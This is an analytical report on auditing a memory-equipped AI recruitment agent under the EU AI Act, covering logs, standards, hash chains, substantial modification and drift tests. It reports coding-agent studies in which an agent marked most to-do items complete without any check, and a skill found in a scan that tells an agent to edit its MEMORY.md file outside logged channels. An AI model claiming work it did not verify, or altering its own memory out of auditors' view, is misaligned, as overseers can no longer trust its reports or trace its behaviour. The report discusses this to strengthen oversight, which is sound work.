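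Older systems may also be exempt. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but they came out before the amendment took effect, so a buyer should check the amended wording. A memory entry can change an agent's behaviour without changing its design in any ordinary sense, so an agent could keep changing for years and still count as an old system. For systems intended for public authorities, the draft gives a final compliance date of 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

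### The European standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on European standards for the technical detail. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025.

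prEN 18286, one of the two most relevant drafts, covers the quality management system that a provider uses to run its development and compliance work. It completed its public enquiry in January 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. The European Parliament reports that a standard on this subject came out in October, presumably the finished version. The rest of the set was still in development.

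The second, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. In early 2026 it was a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish by the end of the year and had agreed to shorten the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. prEN 18229-1 is the more useful of the two for a buyer of an agent with memory, because it could specify whether logs must include memory writes and retrievals.

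According to Nannini and colleagues, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". This could happen in security, for example, because researchers published detailed classifications of attacks on agents after the drafters had finished a cycle of work on the cybersecurity standard, and the early 2026 drafts did not yet reflect them.

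Nannini and colleagues reply that the Act is technology-neutral, regulating what a system does and whom it affects so that lawmakers need not rewrite it for each new architecture. They add that the draft risk management standard requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. On their reading, a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot comply with the Act's existing requirements.

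That is a good answer to the charge that agents fall outside the law, but it is less helpful to a vendor deciding which events to log or an auditor deciding whether the log is complete. A standard can name memory explicitly while the law stays neutral about technology, and the Act itself already lists specific log contents for biometric identification. If prEN 18229-1 requires only "relevant events", two vendors could both claim to meet it even if only one could show that the February entry influenced the May shortlist.

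## What records would let an auditor reconstruct what an agent did?

To reconstruct why the recruitment agent rejected someone in May, an auditor needs to know what the agent did, which memory entries it retrieved for that decision, and where those entries came from. An ordinary activity log may cover only what the agent did. The AI Act requires logs but leaves their contents largely unspecified, so the vendor and the company have to decide which fields to keep.

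### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can defend a conclusion about an agent. The conclusion has to identify an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected. Each condition can fail while the others hold, as these examples from the recruitment agent show:

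| Condition | Auditor's question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent searched the applicant database, but not what it searched for or found |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not that another recruiter had refused an hour earlier |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | A rule limits each preference to one manager's vacancies, but the log omits whose preference it was |
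| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the tool that sent a rejection email, but not the person or agent that asked for it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Every field is there, in a table that the vendor's staff can edit |

Nian and colleagues define separate measures for whether evidence exists (coverage) and whether it is good enough to use (fidelity). If a log mentions all 400 of a month's decisions but keeps only three of the six fields needed to reconstruct each one, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 50%. A vendor that advertises complete logging may mean only coverage. The framework leaves each organisation to set its own minimum scores and gives no evidence on where to set them.

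### One missing field

Suppose the company now adopts the table's rule that the agent may apply a manager's preference only to that manager's vacancies. To check whether a decision followed the rule, an auditor needs to know which entries the agent retrieved, whose preference each one records, and who opened the vacancy. If the memory software never stored whose preference it was, the auditor cannot do this, however many events the log contains.

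Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields a rule needs, and let *R* be the set of fields an auditor can recover from all the relevant steps combined. The auditor can decide whether the agent complied with the rule only if *F* ⊆ *R*, meaning that every needed field is recoverable. If even one needed field is missing from all of the steps, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate".

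The result follows almost directly from the definition, and the paper says that it is not deep. The definition is also slightly too strict, because if the agent retrieved no entries for a decision, it complied with the company's rule regardless of whose preferences the memory held. A company should still write its rules first, list the fields each one needs, and compare that list with the log format before the agent starts work.

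The framework covers only rules that software could check mechanically, such as a four-fifths limit on the difference in shortlisting rates, and not general rules such as "Do not discriminate". Checking that limit requires a record of each applicant's group, which the company may not have.

### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their case with three studies, all using tools that team members built. None includes a complete audit of an agent in use.

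The researchers cite a security scan to show that public agent software is poorly prepared for audits. Their tool examined the code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it and reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The researchers argue that a system with such basic security faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure logging.

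The count may also be too high. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, its automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. In the scan of six projects, 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier.

The evidence on speed is more direct. A program called Aegis checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also records the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took about 23 milliseconds or more. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

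If the recruitment agent made 20 tool calls per application, Aegis would add about a minute of delay a month. At the rate in the test, it would also raise about 96 false alarms a month, and dealing with those would take far longer than the delay. A company that only wanted records could log the calls without blocking any.

However, logging tool calls would not be enough for this agent. Its memory software automatically adds entries to the model's input, so retrieving the February preference involves no tool call for Aegis to intercept.

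The last study tests what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Its method subtly influences the model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that identifies each agent in a group. In groups of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words). In a test without any agent identifiers, it achieved 21.5% to 24.5% attribution, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods.

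This works only if the developers set it up in advance. It can help show which agent wrote a rejection, but not which memory entries that agent had retrieved.

### A log of the memory itself

The memory store shows only what the agent remembers now. Ding and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot trace an entry's origin if the agent did not record it when writing the entry. In their comparison of storage methods, engineers can edit an item in a typical search index but cannot return the index to its state on an earlier date. They can do that with an event log that the software only adds to, so an agent with a searchable memory needs such a log alongside it.

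For the February entry, the log might look like this (the entry numbers and later events are invented):

| Date | Operation | Text afterwards | Recorded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Write entry 148 | For analyst roles, this manager prefers continuous employment | Manager A's four rejections and one compliment |
| 10 June | Merge with entries 301 and 466 | Managers prefer continuous employment | Nightly clean-up job |
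| 19 June | Delete | None | Recruiter C |

An auditor who inspected only the memory store on 15 June would find a general rule that the agent did not have in May. On 20 June the auditor would find nothing. The log shows the wording at each date, and it should also list anything the agent built from the entry, such as a screening procedure. (Data protection law may limit how long the company can keep the deleted text.)

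The log has to cover every way the agent can change its memory. In the OpenClaw scan, Nian and colleagues found a skill containing instructions for the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An agent with general permission to edit files could do this without using the memory software, so a log kept by that software would not record the change.

For each decision, the agent's software should also record which memory entries it gave to the model and which version of each. If it retrieved none, it should record that, because an empty field could also mean that the logging failed.

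Timing is a poor substitute for this record. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 sessions of one developer's work with a coding agent and looked for files that the agent changed in one session and read in another. The median gap was 8.8 days. A rule that linked two sessions when the second started within ten minutes of the first ending found only 6 of the 24 connected pairs. The February entry affected a shortlist about a hundred days after the agent wrote it.

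### One record for one rejected applicant

Suppose that on 14 May the agent rejected applicant 0417 for an analyst vacancy opened by manager B. The log record could contain these fields:

| Field | Invented value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Mark application 0417 "rejected" | What did the agent try to do? |
| Outcome | Database confirmed the change at 10:32 | Did the action take effect? |
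| Inputs | CV 0417, version 1; job description 88, version 2 | What material did the agent work from? |
| Process | Ranked on first attempt; no retries | What happened before the action? |
| Result | 31st of 70; the top 14 went through | How close was the decision? |
| Requested by | Manager B, through the vacancy form | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Approval | Recruiter C, at 10:31 | Did a person confirm the rejection? |
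| Configuration | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions | Which software made the decision? |
| Retrieved entries | Entry 148, version 1; entry 377, version 2 | What did the agent remember? |
| Memory state | Snapshot of 1 May, plus changes up to number 812 | What else was in its memory? |
| Stated reason | "Less continuous experience than other candidates" | How did the model explain the result? |
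| Hashes | Codes for this record and the previous one | Has anyone altered the log? |

Together with the memory log, this record shows that the agent retrieved manager A's preference when working on manager B's vacancy. It doesn't show that the preference caused the rejection, since a candidate ranked 31st might have missed the top 14 anyway.

The separate outcome field matters because agents sometimes fail at what they attempt. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 40 of 3,548 requested file edits never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as done.

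The stated reason is the field most likely to mislead. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends keeping "reasoning traces", in which the model works through a task in words. A trace that mentions career breaks would give an auditor a useful lead. But the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation can seem complete while leaving out an entry that affected the ranking. An auditor should check it against the other records, as they would an employee's account of their own decision.

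Cheng and colleagues also list the minimum records to keep: changes in the agent's state, its activity, its decisions and escalations, and its interactions with people. The list does not mention memory, so a vendor could claim to meet it without logging any of the memory entries the agent retrieved. They illustrate the framework with an email agent but do not test it.

### Replaying a decision

The company can save a full snapshot of the memory each month and rebuild any later state by applying the logged changes in order. Saving one after every decision would be wasteful. For the May rejection, an auditor would load the snapshot of 1 May and apply each change up to number 812. The company should test this procedure in advance by rebuilding a recent state and comparing it with the live memory.

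In a vendor's documents, "replay" can mean either rereading a log or running the model again. Khan and Kumar K S replayed a log of 42,398 events twice and got identical results, but their software only reread the log. Rereading can establish what the agent did, but an auditor has to rerun the model with the restored memory to find out whether it would do the same again.

An exact rerun is often impossible because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The agent might reject applicant 0417 on one run and shortlist the same person on the next, so a single rerun with entry 148 and another without it would prove almost nothing. Snapshots are still useful because they let an auditor run the decision many times. If the agent shortlists the applicant in 10 of 50 runs with the entry and 35 of 50 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

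These runs must not affect real applicants, so the auditor needs a test environment in which the agent cannot send emails or change the database. The log should also keep the results that tools returned in May, because the database has changed since.

The auditor faces a more serious obstacle if the supplier has withdrawn the version of the language model that the agent used. The company can save the agent's memory, instructions and tool settings, but it usually cannot save the weights of a model that runs on someone else's servers. Its snapshot would then refer to a model that nobody outside the supplier can run. The auditor could still use the logged history, but could no longer test whether the memory entry made a difference.

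### How hash chaining reveals changes

Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change a record unnoticed. The second level, append-only storage, prevents records from being deleted or reordered. The third adds hash chaining, which links the records mathematically, and the fourth adds digital signatures, which also let an outsider verify the records without relying on the original system.

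A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and with a sound method it is impractical to find other data that gives the same one. A chain works like this:

1. The software writes a new record, say number 500, in a fixed format.
2. It combines that record with the hash of record 499.
3. It calculates a hash of the combination and stores it with record 500.
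4. It uses this hash in the same way when it writes record 501.
5. An auditor later recalculates every hash in order and compares the results with the stored ones.

If *e*ᵢ is record number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, *H* is the hash function and ∥ means "joined to", then:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *e*ᵢ)

Suppose a vendor employee removes entry 148 from the May record to hide the vendor's role. The record's recalculated hash would no longer match the stored one. To conceal the change, the employee would have to replace that hash and the hash of every later record.

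Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite its hash chain in seconds. The company should receive the latest hash every day and store it where the vendor cannot reach it. If the vendor later rewrites the chain, the new hashes will not match the company's copies. This also helps when the log is digitally signed, because a vendor that holds the signing key could sign an altered log.

A hash chain cannot show that a record was complete or true when the software wrote it. It also cannot reveal changes made before the hashes were added. If the vendor adds hashes in July to a log that its staff could edit in May, an auditor cannot use them to tell whether staff changed entries before July.

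### Claims and checks

Agents often report that they have finished or checked something, and a log should keep such reports separate from evidence that the check took place. To compare the two, Khan and Kumar K S of Intel divided their 45 coding sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. They then used a program to look for any sign of a check after the last edit, such as running the code, opening the resulting web page or running a test.

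An estimated 23.4% of episodes ended without a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). This estimate is corrected for errors that the first author found by inspecting samples. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after making edits, 186 of them (57.8%) without a check in between.

The measured rate of unchecked episodes depends heavily on what counts as a check. The program's first version put the rate at 42.1% because it missed many informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that the final version found.

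All the sessions came from the first author's computer and used one coding product, so the figures may not apply to other users or agents. Checks that the developer made by hand do not appear in the logs, which could make the rate too high. But the program counted a check even if the code failed it, so fewer episodes ended with a successful check than the figures suggest.

The same distinction applies to a message from the recruitment agent such as "employment dates verified". The log should show the step in which the agent compared the dates, and that step should come after the last change to the applicant's file.

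### Storage and secrets

Detailed logs can be small and quick to verify. In the Soei study, researchers reduced 76.1 MB of raw transcripts, covering five months of one developer's sessions, to a 15.2 MB hash-chained log. A laptop could verify the whole chain in about a third of a second. If the recruitment agent's software kept 100 kilobytes per application, including the full text given to the model, it would need about 480 MB a year. At the same rate, an agent that made a million decisions a month would need 100 gigabytes a month, though storing repeated text only once could save much of that space.

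Keeping only recent history to save space can discard much of what an auditor needs. Six of the 45 transcripts were longer than 2 MiB (about two million characters), and those six held 48.1% of all the data. A tool that could reload only 2 MiB per session would lose much of the longest transcripts.

Sensitive content is a greater problem than size. In the raw transcripts, 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Khan and Kumar K S therefore left all message and file content out of their log. That makes the log safer and smaller, but it would not work for the recruitment agent, because an auditor has to read entry 148 to see what was wrong with it. The company could instead keep the text in a separate store with restricted access and put only its hash in the main log. An auditor could then use the hash to detect any later change to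 the text.

### Tracing through the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to databases and other tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe credits the latest version of MCP with better control over which systems an agent can reach, but criticises the protocol for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging.

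The criticism is mostly fair, although the July 2026 version improved tracing. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), that version standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a code that accompanies a request from one program to the next. If every program passes the code on, a company can see a tool call and everything that followed from it as one connected record. But the proposal behind the change, published by Model Context Protocol, only specifies the format and doesn't require programs to pass the code on.

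The new version also drops the protocol's session identifier, which linked the separate requests an agent made to the same server. Developers who want that link must provide it themselves. The protocol's own logging feature is also being phased out, though it will keep working for at least a year. For structured logs, the announcement points developers to OpenTelemetry, a general open-source system for monitoring software.

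Using one monitoring system for everything is sensible engineering, but it means buyers can't treat a vendor's support for MCP as evidence that the vendor keeps usable logs. Even a complete MCP trace covers only what passes through the protocol. It would include the recruitment agent's database searches but not the entries that the memory software adds to the model's text, unless the vendor built the memory as an MCP tool.

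### ISO/IEC 24970 and the European logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is close to completion. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ended in February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June.

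Public listings differ on the standard's current status. StandICT.eu still shows a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international text is finished, but describes the European version as a final draft. Buyers should check that ISO has published the standard before citing it in a contract.

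The AI Act's presumption of compliance depends on European standards, so following ISO/IEC 24970 will not by itself give a vendor that presumption. Smith explains that the European standards build on the international technical work. The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, reached public enquiry in spring 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in support of the Act, which covers quality management, on 30 July, earlier than the October date in the European Parliament's timeline.

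The draft standard prEN 18229-1 gives an auditor some basis for asking about memory. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes in a system's internal factors, such as its data or performance, from changes in external ones, such as its users. A new memory entry changes the system's data, so it fits the internal category well. But the draft also relies on risk management to identify which events a system should log. A vendor that never considered memory a risk could therefore leave the February entry out of its log and still believe it had followed the standard.

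## When does accumulated change require a new approval?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk agent needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the Act does not settle whether 900 memory entries can add up to one. The answer depends largely on what the vendor declared before the sale. The company can decide separately whether it still accepts the agent. It can repeat January's tests at any time, and has good reason to do so long before the law requires the vendor to act.

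### Substantial modification

Article 3(23) sets two conditions. The change must be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The recruitment agent has the same purpose in June as in January, so only compliance is in question. A falling shortlisting rate for one group may mean that the agent no longer meets the requirements on accuracy and risk management, or it may reflect a different set of applicants. The Act is inconsistent about how certain the effect on compliance must be. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while *Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new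 operating system. Recitals guide courts but do not override the articles, so a vendor could argue that the narrower wording applies.

After a substantial modification, the system must go through a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that this applies even if the system "continues to be used by the current deployer", so a vendor cannot object that the agent never left the customer. For recruitment systems, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The vendor that designed the memory would therefore also judge whether the memory had changed the agent too much, unless a market surveillance authority stepped in.

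### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) contains an exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*).

A vendor that wants this exemption has to accept that an agent with a frozen model can "learn". Recital 128 supports this reading, because it describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and does not mention model weights. Memory fits that description well. But the vendor could then hardly deny that the Act's duty to control feedback loops applies, since that duty, like the exemption, covers systems that continue to learn.

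If the vendor states only that "the agent adapts to users' preferences over time" in its documentation, it could claim to have planned everything the agent did between January and June. A more careful vendor might declare that the agent applies each manager's preferences only to that manager's vacancies, deletes them after a year, and keeps each group's shortlisting rate within five points of the test result. Under that declaration, writing the February entry was a planned change, but using it for another manager in May was not, and June's eight-point fall exceeded the limit.

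The vague version should not qualify, because a sentence that excludes nothing determines nothing in advance. Schnurr (2026) supports this reading in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Schnurr writes that learned changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, since anything beyond them could create new risks. Schnurr also observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition avoids later assessments, but the provider has to assess everything it covers.

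### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company that uses an AI system can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, making a substantial modification to one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In Schnurr's example of the last case, a company licenses a general chat system, builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants, and then has to carry out its own conformity assessment.

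According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), substantial modification is generally not an option for off-the-shelf tools with a specific function. That is true of tools that customers can only configure, but the recruitment agent, which is also off-the-shelf, changes every day as customers talk to it.

It is doubtful that the company itself made a modification. Its managers expressed preferences while using the product as intended, and the vendor's software determined what to store and when to apply it. A deployer who follows the instructions probably does not become a provider merely because the agent stores information from use. The answer would change if the company loaded five years of past hiring decisions into the memory against the vendor's instructions.

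The vendor remains responsible for the change unless the deployer has taken over the role of provider. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the system without specifying who must make it, and the provider has the duty to have a conformity assessment done.

When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider must supply information, technical access and other help. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the company that modified the agent to tell the original provider, so a vendor could be unaware that a customer's agent has legally become a different product.

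### Anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues divide changes in a running agent into three cases:

| Case | Examples | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | Choosing among documented tools; learning within one session; retrieving stored documents | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
| Continued learning | Updating the model's weights from live data or users' feedback | Possibly, if the first assessment did not cover it |
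| Emergent drift | Using tools in new ways; building up memory across sessions that shifts what the agent does | The hardest case, because the provider may not know that it has happened |

The recruitment agent falls into two of these categories at once. When it uses the February entry, it is technically retrieving a stored document, but the entries also build up across sessions and change whom it shortlists, which is emergent drift. An auditor therefore cannot use the mechanism to decide whether the agent needs a new approval, and has to compare what the agent now does with the limits in the vendor's first assessment. If that assessment set no limits, the comparison is impossible.

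Nannini and colleagues conclude from the third case that a provider fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release if it cannot show that its agent still behaves as assessed and cannot detect when it stops doing so. They therefore say that, under current law, high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot be sold in the EU.

The timing is wrong. The high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply until December 2027, so the conclusion is a forecast about what will be lawful then.

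The answer also depends on what "untraceable" means. The company could detect June's gap by counting shortlisted applicants, even if nobody could say which memory entry caused it. Detecting drift is enough to start a new assessment, and most of the requirements Nannini and colleagues cite concern whether the provider can show that the system still performs acceptably. A provider that measures drift has a better legal case than one that doesn't, even if it can't explain the drift. Its case might still fail, because it is hard to arrange human oversight of a change that the overseers cannot explain.

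The argument is strong for drift that nobody can detect. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, and a provider with no measurements after January has no evidence that its system does. The Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy affects how much drift is acceptable, but somebody still has to measure the drift.

This conclusion still allows agents to have memory. Nannini and colleagues describe a minimum that a provider could meet: regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with the assessed baseline, automatic alerts, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets Article 3(23). Meeting it may be difficult, because they also report in footnotes that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in systems of several agents. The recruitment agent is an easier case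 because it produces a shortlist, which anyone can count, whereas an office assistant that writes emails and edits files produces no single number to track.

### The Blue Guide's test for software changes

The AI Act borrowed "substantial modification" from the EU's general product law. The European Commission explains that law in the Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook that national authorities rely on heavily. Nannini and colleagues set out its three-part test for software. An update turns a product into a new one if:

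1. it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen;
3. someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

This test works for a new software release, which has a date, an author and a previous version to compare it with. The recruitment agent's memory has none of these. If an auditor applies the test to each of the 900 entries separately, every entry probably passes, since none noticeably raises the risk on its own. Together, the entries may well have raised the risk, but the auditor can't identify a particular update or day that made the product new. The test also makes whoever carries out the modification responsible for it, and here several managers and a piece of software contributed.

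Nannini and colleagues add that the third condition also fits badly, because the same installation changes without anyone supplying it again. They call the overall mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. They overstate the problem with the third condition, at least for high-risk systems, because Article 43(4) expressly covers a modified system that stays with its current deployer. The first two conditions remain difficult.

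Schnurr notes that, under the Blue Guide, a provider need not repeat tests or rewrite documents on matters that the modification did not affect, which would make a new assessment cheaper. If only the ranking has drifted, the vendor could retest the ranking and leave the rest of its file unchanged.

### Schnurr's recruitment cases

Schnurr's main example resembles the invented company's case. A retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the provider's first assessment did not anticipate these changes, Schnurr thinks they are likely to be a substantial modification.

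Schnurr then gives four milder variants and leaves each of them open:

| Variant | How memory could produce something similar |
|---|---|
| The company extends the system to all its job roles | The agent applies a preference about analysts to every vacancy |
| HR retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift results between groups | The agent stores what managers liked in recent months |
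| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | The agent learns to check employment dates before skills |
| The vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer one | None, though the new model may read the old entries differently |

In the first three variants, somebody decides to make the change. An agent with memory can change in much the same way without anyone deciding that it should, so people are less likely to ask whether the change is substantial. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list the layers at which changes occur, from the model to its safeguards and the people who oversee it. The proposed list includes new data sources and revised instructions but does not name memory, which a final version should include.

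Schnurr's main worry is that the threshold will be set too low. AI products change constantly, and if every update could trigger a new assessment, vendors and their customers might put off improvements. A low threshold could also turn many deployers into providers, for instance when HR staff use a general office assistant to compare a few CVs. Schnurr concludes that routine changes should normally stay outside the rules.

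CERRE's members include companies that would benefit from a high threshold. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its content. The argument still has merit, because a vendor that faces months of paperwork for each new model may keep an old one with known faults.

Schnurr also recognizes the opposite risk, that a long series of small updates could undermine the rules. Schnurr suggests that regulators could consider periodically checking whether changes that were each minor have together become substantial, but warns about the extra work. For an agent with memory, such a check matters more than any threshold for single changes, because none of the 900 entries would cross such a threshold.

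### Guidance so far

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not seem to have published guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act. The draft guidelines it issued in May cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Schnurr wrote in June that the Commission's AI Office was also preparing guidelines on modification.

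The closest official text on what counts as a substantial modification concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products and defines the term almost as the AI Act does. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced this non-binding guidance, which includes 67 practical examples, in July. The earlier draft, which Schnurr describes, looked at whether an update allows new kinds of attack or makes known risks more likely. The method would suit the AI Act, but the February entry would not count under those factors because it did not make an attack easier.

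Article 27 imposes a different duty with a much lower trigger. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November, explains that they must update the information whenever they consider that any element of it has changed or is out of date. This applies whether or not the provider planned the change. A city council using the recruitment agent would have to revise its assessment if the memory began to put a new group of applicants at risk, even if the vendor had no duty to reassess anything. The invented company, as an ordinary private employer, would usually fall outside Article 27.

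### Declaring changes in advance, as with medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers of medical devices obtain approval for future changes. Congress authorised these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on writing one for AI software two years later. The process runs like this:

1. **Describe the changes.** The manufacturer lists the specific modifications it expects to make. It might plan to retrain software that finds lung nodules so that it also works with another make of scanner. The plan states whether each change will happen automatically, and whether it will reach all devices or only those at one site.
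2. **Write a protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. **Assess the impact.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
4. **Obtain authorisation.** The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to market the device.
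5. **Make the changes.** The manufacturer follows the protocol and keeps the results. It needs no new application for a change that stays within the plan and passes its tests.
6. **Return to the regulator for anything else.** A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

Article 43(4) follows the same idea, and a recruitment vendor could use the FDA's headings for its own technical documentation. Step 3 would be especially useful because it requires assessing the combined effect of changes, which ISO/IEC 42001 and the Blue Guide's test both leave out.

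This approach is harder to apply to the recruitment vendor, which would normally approve its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a medical device manufacturer's plan before the device reaches patients. The manufacturer also knows what it is going to change, while the recruitment vendor cannot list the sentences that its customers' managers will prompt the agent to store. The vendor would therefore have to declare kinds of entry, and limits on their effect, instead of individual changes.

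The medical model also relies on testing each change before release, whereas the agent can use a memory entry as soon as it writes one. A vendor could add this test by holding new entries in a waiting area. Once a week, the software would add them to a copy of the memory, run the agent with that copy on a fixed set of test applications, and put the entries into use only if the results stayed within the declared limits. An auditor could then examine a series of dated changes instead of a continuous process. The agent would be up to a week late in learning what a manager wants, which seems tolerable in recruitment but would not suit an agent that has to remember a customer's complaint the next morning.

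Even a good plan covers only the system it describes. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and each passes its results to the next. One vendor updates the software that scores patients' risk before surgery, as its plan allows. The update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the system that monitors patients for deterioration after surgery was validated on the old scores and may now perform worse. If the recruitment agent's rankings feed a separate scheduling agent, an approved change to the first could likewise make the second perform worse.

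### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Suppose the second group's shortlisting rate fell from 20% in January to 12% in June in five equal steps of 1.6 percentage points, with 200 applicants from the group each month. A standard way to compare two months is to divide the difference between their rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*)

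Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *p̄* is their average, and *n* is the number of applicants in each month. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 needs an explanation, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero only 5% of the time.

From January to February the rate falls from 0.200 to 0.184, so *p̄* is 0.192. The denominator is √(2 × 0.192 × 0.808 / 200), or 0.0394, and *z* is 0.016 / 0.0394, about 0.4. By June the rate is 0.120, so *p̄* for January to June is 0.16, the denominator is √(2 × 0.16 × 0.84 / 200), or 0.0367, and *z* is 0.08 / 0.0367, about 2.2. *z* is higher because the difference in rates is five times as large while the denominator has hardly changed.

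| Month | Shortlisting rate | *z* against the month before | *z* against January |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 18.4% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| March | 16.8% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| April | 15.2% | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| May | 13.6% | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| June | 12.0% | 0.48 | 2.18 |

If a company compared each month only with the last, its test would flag any one of these steps about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm if the agent had not changed. The decline could continue at the same pace until the following February, when the agent would shortlist nobody from the second group, and no single step would have an expected *z* above 1.3.

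The company should therefore keep January as its reference and replace it only through a recorded decision. A monitoring tool that learns "normal" behaviour from recent weeks moves the reference along with the drift, without such a decision.

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Real monthly figures vary around the values in the table, so comparing June with January would detect a true fall to 12% only about 59% of the time. Even if nothing has changed, five monthly comparisons with January have a roughly 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing the agent on more cases at the start makes detection more likely. With 2,000 applicants from the second group in the baseline test, perhaps drawn from past vacancies, June's *z* would rise to 2.7 and the chance of detection to about 80%.

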